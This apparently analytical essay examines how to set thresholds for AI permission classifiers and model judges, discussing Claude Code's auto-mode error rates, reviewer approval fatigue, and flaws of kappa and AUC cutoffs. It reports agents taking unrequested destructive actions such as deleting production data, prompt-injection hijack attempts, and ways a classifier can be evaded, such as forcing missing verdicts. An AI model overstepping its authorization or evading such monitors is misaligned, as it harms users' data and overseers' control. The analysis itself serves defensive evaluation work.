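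The junior can also hand over a task before finishing it. Shaikh's junior updates its estimate of success with every word it writes, and waiting for one more word adds little cost and may make the right choice clear. In a simulation, the best policy was to hand over early only if the chance of success fell below a threshold of 2% to 8%, and to hand over at the end if it was below 75%. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% of answers right. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68%, cost more and got 93.4% right.

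In the programming test, Shaikh used a simpler version with a single threshold. Stopping the junior partway through reached 75% accuracy with slightly fewer generated words than the junior alone would use. Letting the junior finish every answer and then handing over the ones it was least confident about took 41% more words than the junior alone. This comparison counts words from the larger and smaller models equally, so it understates the cost of both methods.

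As with the other agents, the weak point is that the junior's estimate has to be right. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold that compares handing over with finishing alone, wrong estimates raise the cost by at most the cost of an error times the average size of the mistake in the estimate. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes in the simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also asked for help less often, on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, whatever its threshold.

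### Approval fatigue

In practice, reviewers miss a larger share of errors as the number of requests grows, though we have so far treated that share as fixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many prompts in a row stop paying close attention to them.

High approval rates are the most common evidence that users approve requests reflexively, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many are clicking reflexively. However, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve at least 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is somewhat better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they clearly read some requests, although they may reject plans for reasons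 unrelated to danger.

In the trial discussed below, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws the conclusion that a gate which asks more often can be less safe. Anthropic's figures show how. Suppose one gate asks about everything, and its tired reviewer stops 5% of the harmful actions. Another gate asks so rarely that its reviewer stays as alert as the testers were early on, but it sends only 70% of the harmful actions for review. The second reviewer stops 17% of those, or about 12% of the total, more than twice as many. (This assumes that the number of prompts caused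 the decline, and not some other difference between short and long sessions.)

Many users turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a harmless-looking command that ran a script containing the real instructions. Uninformative prompts raise the miss rate even for a reviewer who isn't tired.

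There is also a reason to ask *more* often than the simple threshold suggests, which is that unreviewed errors can build on one another. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a purchasing agent that misreads one vendor's web page and places 40 bad orders before anyone looks. They let $a$ be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, $c_r$ the cost of a review and $h$ the basic expected harm of an unreviewed action. The cost per action is

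$$c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly errors spread. Without any spread, the answer is all or nothing, and the team should review everything if $h$ is larger than $c_r$ and nothing if it is smaller. With spread, the best share can lie in between, at $(c_r-h)/(2\beta h)$. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and the expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the agent should take 78% of actions alone. If the harm is 80% of that cost, the share drops to 8%. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, and their model has no fatigue in it, so its reviewers are as sharp on the last action as on the first.

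### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented gate of this kind. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. File reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without being checked by its classifier. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

As described earlier, a quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Anthropic published error rates for both in March 2026:

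| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the first stage alone would raise about 84,900 false alarms and miss 66 dangerous actions. Both stages together would raise about 4,000 false alarms and miss 170. The second stage therefore avoids about 80,900 false alarms but adds 104 misses, or about 780 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

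If one action in 100 were dangerous, the break-even would be 77 false alarms, and if one in 10,000 were, it would be about 7,800. A team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its own base rate to judge whether Anthropic's setting suits it.

The decision also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Auto mode is designed to limit this harm. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 780 retries take six and a half hours. The second stage is then worthwhile for mistakes that someone can repair in an afternoon, but not for the loss of a production database.

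Each false alarm would probably cost more if there were many more of them. Auto mode calls in the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the first stage alone, an agent doing harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 classified actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Users who kept hitting the limit might well switch to the mode without checks, and then the gate would catch nothing.

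Auto mode is easy to justify over having no gate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it raises about five false alarms for each dangerous action it catches, so it is worth using if preventing a dangerous action is worth more than about five retries.

### How far to trust the 17%

The miss rate for the whole pipeline is estimated from 52 actions, of which it presumably missed nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The break-even is even less certain, because the difference between the two stages is only five or six actions. Sampling error in that difference alone could put the break-even anywhere from about 400 to 1,800 false alarms.

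The 52 actions are also a non-random sample, drawn from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. The test therefore omits any dangerous actions that looked so reasonable that nobody noticed them, and a classifier might well be more likely to miss those too.

Moving the threshold may not be the best way to reduce the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside test, points to the same weakness,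 with 10 misses on 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and judges it by what the user would otherwise do. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who skips all permission checks, but it may be a step backward for someone who reads every command carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully ordinary users read commands.

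### The classifier against 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial that measured how often people and a classifier block dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

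The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, asking people like these testers to approve everything that the classifier passes would take about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous action caught.

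The trial counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything or a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also have counted false alarms on similar harmless commands. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March can't be used for this, because it comes from different commands and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

This omission probably doesn't reverse the result. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier catches about 0.75 more dangerous actions than the testers for every 1,000 actions. Even if it raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions, as the first stage did in March, and the testers raised none, it would raise about 113 false alarms for each extra catch. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would raise about five for each extra catch.

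The other gap is harder to fill. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer whose unsaved work is at risk may read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* stopped 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, more than four times the testers' rate of 13.6%. The two groups saw different actions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the rate for human reviewers is not fixed.

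Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

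These are shares of *flagged* sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

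Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in a post announcing the product's new default. According to the same post, business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the test to succeed. Two outside companies took part in other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without any gate, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

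The 13.6% figure supports the decision to change the default for people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that careful review is useless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The formula with $m$ leads to the same recommendation, because an error in production may be as bad as thousands of interruptions, and someone who reviews only a few such changes is more likely to read them.

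### Actions the classifier never approves

Under a cost-based rule, any action should go ahead if the agent is likely enough to be right. Auto mode makes an exception for sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes "soft" rules, which block an action such as overwriting a project's history unless the user has specifically asked for it, from "hard" rules, which block an action whatever the user has said. To take an action that a hard rule blocks, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

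A hard rule, taken literally, sets the threshold at 100%, which would be correct only if a leak had infinite cost. Companies don't treat leaks that way, since their employees send code to outside parties every day.

A hard rule can still make sense in terms of expected cost if the classifier's accuracy is limited. Suppose a leak is 10,000 times as bad as making the user run the command, so the threshold is 99.99%. If the classifier mistakes vague remarks for consent in even 1 of every 1,000 cases where its confidence is highest, it is right at most 99.9% of the time in those cases. It can then never reach the threshold, and the best policy is to block every time. The classifier misjudges consent more often than anything else. The rule also does little harm when it blocks a legitimate transfer, because the user can still make the transfer with one extra step.

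Auto mode treats missing verdicts similarly. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic's guide to its permission modes. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a simple expected-cost calculation would let an unchecked action through unless a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. But an attacker who could make the classifier fail could then get past it, so the base rate might be much higher for actions without a verdict than for ordinary ones.

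The law can impose a hard rule too. European data protection law restricts some decisions that have legal effects on a person, and Darapaneni and colleagues never allow an agent to make these alone, whatever the expected costs. They suggest measuring the cost of this rule by the extra cost of reviews that the organization would otherwise skip.

A hard rule doesn't remove the need for a threshold, because the classifier must still decide which actions the rule covers. For example, pushing a company's code to its private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may be a leak. The classifier uses the user's messages, the commands and a list of trusted destinations to distinguish the two, and it can flag a routine push or miss a leak.

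## Whether standard cutoffs mislead

A cutoff such as an AUC of 0.8 is harmless if it only labels a result, but it does harm if researchers rework their results to get a better label or if teams that follow it end up with worse evaluators. Good evidence from medicine shows that researchers do rework their results. Nobody seems to have checked this for AI evaluators, but arithmetic alone shows that a kappa cutoff can lead a team to choose the worse of two judges.

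### Published AUCs just above the cutoffs

White and colleagues reasoned that if researchers were aiming for an AUC of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, published values would cluster just above those numbers. In July 2022 they downloaded all of PubMed, the main index of medical research, and wrote a program that extracted 306,888 AUCs from 96,986 abstracts. They excluded the 31% that were ends of confidence intervals. They also excluded values with only one decimal place, because rounding alone would produce spikes at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts.

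If no one cared about cutoffs, the distribution of AUC values should be smooth, though its exact shape is unknown. Instead, White and colleagues found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. The jumps remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract.

Errors in the program don't explain the pattern. White and colleagues checked 300 of the abstracts by hand and found that the program had correctly handled 98% of those with an AUC and 93% of those without. It sometimes recorded a cutoff mentioned in an abstract as a result, which added false values of exactly 0.70 or 0.80. But the bins count a value of exactly 0.70 as below the cutoff, so these mistakes make the jump look smaller than it is.

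The pattern is weaker evidence of intent. White and colleagues call it "hacking" and list ways to do it, such as trying hundreds of combinations of predictors, dropping patients who are hard to fit or picking the luckiest random seed. They accept that some researchers believe these things are standard practice. Nobody can tell from a histogram, either, whether a researcher adjusted a model until it reached 0.80 or honestly built two models and wrote up only the better one. Journals could also contribute by turning down weaker models. However, the pattern also appears in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, and this suggests that authors are more responsible than editors.

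A model with a true AUC of 0.78 and a published one of 0.81 is probably not very dangerous by itself. The finding matters more because it weakens one of the best arguments for standard cutoffs, that people with a stake in the result can't choose them. Even with a fixed cutoff, they can redo the analysis until the result meets it.

### Two criteria for a performance measure

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no model can expect a better score than one that gives the true probabilities. It should also have a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or measuring the value of decisions while properly accounting for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

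F1 is improper because a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the true probabilities at most thresholds. It has no clear purpose because it ignores correct passes, so it gives errors a relative weight that nobody chose based on their costs. F1 also depends on which label counts as the event. If harmful actions are the events and make up 1% of all actions, the judge from earlier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.15. The same verdicts give an F1 of 0.95 if harmless actions are the events.

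Accuracy, kappa and the Youden index are improper too, except at special thresholds. The preprint of the review, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, gives an example. Among 894 women with ovarian tumors, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, more women moved above the 10% risk threshold for advanced surgery, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. All the strictly proper measures improved, but nearly all the summary measures of classification, including accuracy and kappa, got markedly worse, so a team that relied on them would have undone the correction.

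Before the correction, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumors at this threshold. These counts give a kappa of 0.59, so ADNEX would narrowly fail a cutoff of 0.6. But a 10% threshold means that finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, and on that basis using ADNEX is better than giving every woman advanced surgery.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. But they reject cutoffs for the AUC. The AUC ignores costs, so no AUC value can show that a model is useful.

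### How kappa changes with the base rate

Weng and colleagues write kappa in a form that makes its dependence on the base rate easier to see:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity disagrees with the correct labels on 10% of cases at any base rate. If half the cases are events, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. At a 1% base rate, the judge flags 10.8% of cases. Two raters who flagged 10.8% and 1% of cases at random would disagree on 11.6%, so kappa falls to 1 − 0.10/0.116 = 0.14, as given earlier.

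| Base rate | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | substantial | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | substantial | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.59 | moderate | 1 |
| 5% | 0.43 | moderate | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.14 | slight | 11 |

Kappa should fall, because a judge with 11 false alarms per catch is less useful than one with almost none. But how much less useful depends on the value of a catch, and kappa applies the same penalty whatever that value is. At a 1% base rate, even a judge that catches every event needs a specificity of about 98.7% to reach a kappa of 0.6. That allows only 1.3 false alarms per catch, which is far too strict if the events are deleted production databases.

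The value that kappa puts on a catch can be calculated. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $q$ the share of cases the evaluator flags and $c$ the share of all cases that are catches. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{2(c - \pi q)}{\pi + q - 2\pi q}$$

Flagging one more case that has probability $p$ of being an event adds, on average, an amount proportional to $2(p-\pi)$ to the numerator and to $1-2\pi$ to the denominator. When fewer than half of the cases are events, this raises kappa only if

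$$p > \frac{\kappa}{2} + (1-\kappa)\,\pi$$

If an evaluator's scores are calibrated and its best kappa is 0.6 or more, the threshold that maximizes kappa is at least 30%. A team that uses this threshold treats a catch as worth at most 2.3 false alarms.

### Two judges and a cutoff of 0.6

Suppose a team has to choose between two judges, and 5% of its cases are events. Judge A has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and judge B has 95% and 90%. In 10,000 cases, they would do as follows:

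| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 300 | 475 |
| Misses | 200 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 | 950 |
| Kappa at a 5% base rate | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Kappa at a 50% base rate | 0.59 | 0.85 |

A team that requires a kappa of 0.6 would accept A and reject B. But B makes 175 more catches for 855 more false alarms, so it is the better judge once a catch is worth about five false alarms. If a catch is worth 20 false alarms, B's net benefit is about 428 catches per 10,000 cases and A's is 295. The cutoff gives the right answer if a catch is worth only two false alarms, because B's net benefit is then zero.

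If the team tests the judges on a balanced set instead, the same cutoff accepts B and rejects A, even though the judges and the stakes are unchanged.

Advice on kappa often omits the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, gives the formula and then calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

### When violations are rare

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compares model judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the annotators had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involve reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, tampering with the environment and using up resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity and notes that raw agreement was high.

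That explanation gives the judge too much credit. If a judge and a human each flag 1% of 1,000 cases, they would share 0.1 flagged cases on average by chance, so a negative kappa means that they shared none. Their raw agreement would still be 98%. The judge may be missing every real violation, or there may have been too few violations to tell, and neither kappa nor raw agreement shows which. The number of violations and the number the judge caught would be more informative.

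A few cases can also change kappa a lot. In *BAIT* (2026), two people marked passages in 50 news articles that could trigger cognitive biases. For the rarest type, the bandwagon effect, one marked three articles and the other four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but kappa was only 0.23. These counts imply that they had one marked article in common. If they had two in common, kappa would have been 0.54.

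For negativity bias, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other marked 11, and kappa was 0.47. That is the highest value possible with those counts, so the first annotator must have marked all 11 of the second's articles. *BAIT* attributes the disagreement to a difference in threshold. The two annotators may have ranked the articles similarly, but a team that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would reject a judge that showed the same pattern, when it only needed to move the judge's threshold.

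Other researchers replace kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two other coefficients, one of which is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the base rate affects it only through raw agreement.

*RupeeBias* (2026), a study of bias in economic advice from language models, uses PABAK to measure agreement in human checks of its translations, and rates that agreement "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. But Landis and Koch wrote their labels for kappa. At a 1% base rate, a monitor that never flags anything has a PABAK of 0.98 but a kappa of zero.

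*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges of chatbot replies to users with psychosis. It uses kappa because most verdicts were expected to be negative, and it treats kappa as robust to that imbalance. Kappa does expose a judge that always gives the common answer, but its value still depends on how common that answer is. The three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, which the study described with the usual labels "substantial" and "moderate". For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

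An overall score can hide a weak dimension. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which tests judges of investment arguments, set its cutoffs in advance. The average kappa of 0.72 was high enough for publication, but one of the six dimensions, awareness of constraints, reached only 0.20. The benchmark also had a cutoff for each dimension, so it downgraded that result. A standard cutoff can therefore work better when a team applies it to each claim separately.

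### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, released between April 2024 and March 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two answers or call a tie, every judge's raw agreement with humans was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers, and 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

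Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to agreement by chance, but on MT-Bench this can explain only a small part of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48. Its agreement figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while its kappa apparently includes them, so most of the gap probably comes from how the judges handle ties.

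Their results also show what a cutoff of 0.6 would do:

| Benchmark | Range of kappa | Judges above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0 of 21 |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 10 of 21 |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 21 of 21 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the cutoff doesn't distinguish between judges. The low scores on MT-Bench may be due more to the task than to the judges, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Comparing each judge with the agreement among human experts, as Han and colleagues did, would at least account for that disagreement.

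Reliability cutoffs can also mislead, because a judge that makes the same mistakes each time still scores well. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B's judgments were almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same items again (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it had the strongest bias of any judge toward answers in a particular position.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the items wrong. KR-20 was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the correct ones, so an error-free judge would have failed the common cutoff of 0.7.

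In simulations with the same error rate, the reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts an item and how often it wrongly rejects one. For Haiku, these rates were 10.4% and 0.1%, so it was too lenient. A team could combine the two rates with the cost of each kind of error.

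Medical researchers use the same conventions for model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies. Median agreement with experts was 0.83 in the 13 studies compared on that measure, and median kappa was 0.78 in ten. The review lists many other measures, but none that weighs a miss against a false alarm by the harm each does.

Li and colleagues cite a study with 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, and suggest that this can happen when one rating dominates. But these figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which is what two equally common labels would produce, so a low kappa isn't always the result of a skewed test set.

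They also report that one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A team could pass or fail that judge by choosing which figure to report.

### Picking the best answer to a prompt

Cutoffs for correlation can also mislead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied judges that choose the best of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random choice.

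The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation in both sets of scores is between prompts. On some prompts, all the answers have low scores from the judge and low reference scores. This agreement raises the correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of its comparisons ended in ties.

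The choice of test set also affects whether a judge passes a cutoff. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. The higher correlation would pass the cutoff of 0.80 that Han and colleagues used.

Landesberg's results also partly support conventional measures. In a smaller test of five judges, ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by how much each improved the choice of answer. Within-prompt correlation, which should be the better guide, ranked two of them in the wrong order. Five judges aren't many, but overall correlation may be good enough for comparing judges on the same test, even if its value shows little about how useful they are. Landesberg also considers it suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts.

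Landesberg instead derives a cutoff from the decision the judge is used to make. When choosing among four answers, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4 to get about half of the possible improvement. This cutoff is approximate and applies to this kind of data, but a team can use it to see what it would gain from a judge that meets it.

### Cost ratios can be gamed too

Defenders of standard cutoffs can reply that a cost ratio is at least as easy to manipulate, since a company can choose the one that favors its own product. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. At 5%, finding a cancer is worth 19 unnecessary operations, while at 40% it is worth 1.5. A researcher could therefore find a doctor to support almost any ratio in between.

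Most of the tricks that White and colleagues list would also raise net benefit. For example, a researcher who drops the difficult patients will get a better decision curve as well as a better AUC. Net benefit also has a natural target, which is to beat both acting on everyone and acting on no one, and researchers could rework their results until their model reaches it.

This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that standard cutoffs are safer. Companies selling judges A and B could both pass a kappa cutoff of 0.6 without misreporting anything, by testing A at a 5% base rate and B on a balanced set. A reader who sees only the kappa wouldn't notice the difference in base rates. A self-serving cost ratio is easier to spot, and if the company also publishes its counts of catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes, readers can redo the calculation with their own ratio and base rate.

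A decision curve is also harder to manipulate than a single ratio. ADNEX was better than both alternatives at every threshold in the clinicians' range.

### What would settle it

The obvious next step is to repeat White and colleagues' study for AI evaluators, by collecting published kappas and checking whether unusually many fall just above 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody appears to have done this. The nearest precedent is a study that White and colleagues cite, which found the same clustering at 0.7 for Cronbach's alpha. KR-20 is the version of alpha for yes-or-no items.

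Some of the material may already exist. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) instructed its coders to record the agreement values in dataset papers, the number of items behind each value and any scale used to interpret it. An audit of judges could record the same details and compare papers that cite Landis and Koch's scale with papers that don't. If the excess appeared only in those that cite it, the cutoffs would be the likely cause.

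The audit would need thousands of kappa values. If about 2% of kappas normally fall in each bin of 0.01, a collection of 5,000 would have around 100 per bin, and an excess of fewer than 20 could easily be chance. The audit would also have to exclude small balanced test sets, because they would produce spikes even if every researcher were honest. With 50 cases, half of them events, kappa can only change in steps of 0.04, and 80% accuracy gives exactly 0.60.

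Clustering would show that cutoffs affect what researchers publish, but not that teams make worse decisions. To test whether they do, someone could take monitors with published counts, let a team choose one by kappa, and compare it with the monitor that has the highest net benefit over a range of plausible ratios and base rates. If the two choices nearly always matched, the cutoffs would be harmless. The example of judges A and B suggests that the choices would often differ when events are rare and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as is the case for most teams that monitor agents for sabotage.

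## Whether the costs can be known, and who should set them

A threshold calculated from costs looks more exact than the costs are. The 6% threshold for operating on ovarian tumors, for example, rests on cost estimates by Wynants and colleagues. If an unnecessary operation is half as bad as they assumed, the threshold should be 3%, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold should be 11%. They warn that reliable data on costs are rarely available and may not apply to another time or place.

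Teams that use AI evaluators usually know even less. A team that decides that catching one act of sabotage is worth 5,000 false alarms hasn't measured that ratio. The costs also fall on different people. A false alarm may take two minutes of a reviewer's time, while missed sabotage may destroy a customer's data, and they have no particular reason to agree on a ratio. A critic could fairly say that the formula only turns a guess about values into a percentage, which is harder to argue with than the guess itself.

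### Asking for a range

Clinical researchers' main answer is that a team rarely needs the exact ratio. In their 2016 paper on net benefit, Vickers and colleagues start by asking how many biopsies doctors would do to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which doctors can answer from experience. In their example, a urologist wouldn't want to do more than ten, so his threshold is a risk of about 10%, but he can imagine colleagues doing a biopsy at 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should go below 5%, because that is roughly the share of 70-year-olds with aggressive disease, and doctors don't do biopsies on nearly every 70-year-old. Biopsies also cause infections in about 4% of patients. Some patients might want a risk of 15% before they agree, but few would refuse above 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%, which means that finding one cancer is worth 19 unnecessary biopsies at the low end and four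 at the high end.

The lower end of this answer is useful because it rests on current practice and the rate of side effects, both of which the urologist knows. A team with an AI monitor can find limits in the same way. If the team doesn't read the logs of routine jobs, although one in 2,000 contains a real problem, it is treating a catch as worth less than 1,999 wasted reviews. If it investigates every report of lost data, although only one in 50 is genuine, it is treating a catch as worth at least 49 wasted reviews.

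The next step is to check whether the best choice of evaluator changes within the range. In the earlier comparison, which had 500 harmful actions among 10,000, judge A caught 300 with 95 false alarms and judge B caught 475 with 950. B is better than A if a catch is worth more than about five false alarms. Reviewing everything is better than B only if a catch is worth more than 342 false alarms, because catching the last 25 harmful actions would add 8,550 false alarms. A team whose members give answers between 20 and 200 can use B without resolving their disagreement. If the answers range from 49 to 1,999, the team can rule out A but still has to decide whether the last 25 catches are worth the extra reviews.

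Sometimes the choice does change. In the prostate example, the new marker beats biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%, which is inside the urologist's range. A rough ratio is still good enough unless it is wrong by a lot, because the options are nearly equal close to the point where they switch. A doctor with a threshold of 10% who used the marker anyway would lose only about 0.2 cancers' worth of net benefit per 100 men, compared with 1.7 at a threshold of 5%.

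This method still depends on who gives the answers. Vickers and colleagues don't think patients need to help set the range for a research study, since a wide range already covers patients' different preferences. But the urologist is only imagining what patients would accept. Wynants and colleagues report that doctors' judgments tend to differ from patients' and that the patients' views matter more. If many patients dislike biopsies more than their doctors suppose, a decision curve that stops at 20% will leave out the thresholds that apply to them.

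A range also gets wider if it has to cover very different mistakes. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025) discuss model judges in safety-critical work, such as deciding from referral letters which patients need care first after an operation. They propose defining an error's severity by its context, and sending critical judgments to a human when evaluators disagree. Asking about each kind of error separately should give narrower ranges than asking about errors in general.

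### Thirteen years of moving heart thresholds

Costs are hard to settle even for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Researchers have tested statins in large trials, but American guidelines keep changing the level of risk at which a healthy person should take them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered their threshold in 2013, and the US Preventive Services Task Force then set a higher one. In 2019 Wynants and colleagues wrote that the current threshold was still too low, citing detailed analyses of harms and benefits.

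In 2026 the two heart associations nevertheless lowered their thresholds again. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, reports that the guideline recommends treatment for people with a ten-year risk of at least 5% and calls it reasonable from 3% after doctor and patient have discussed it.

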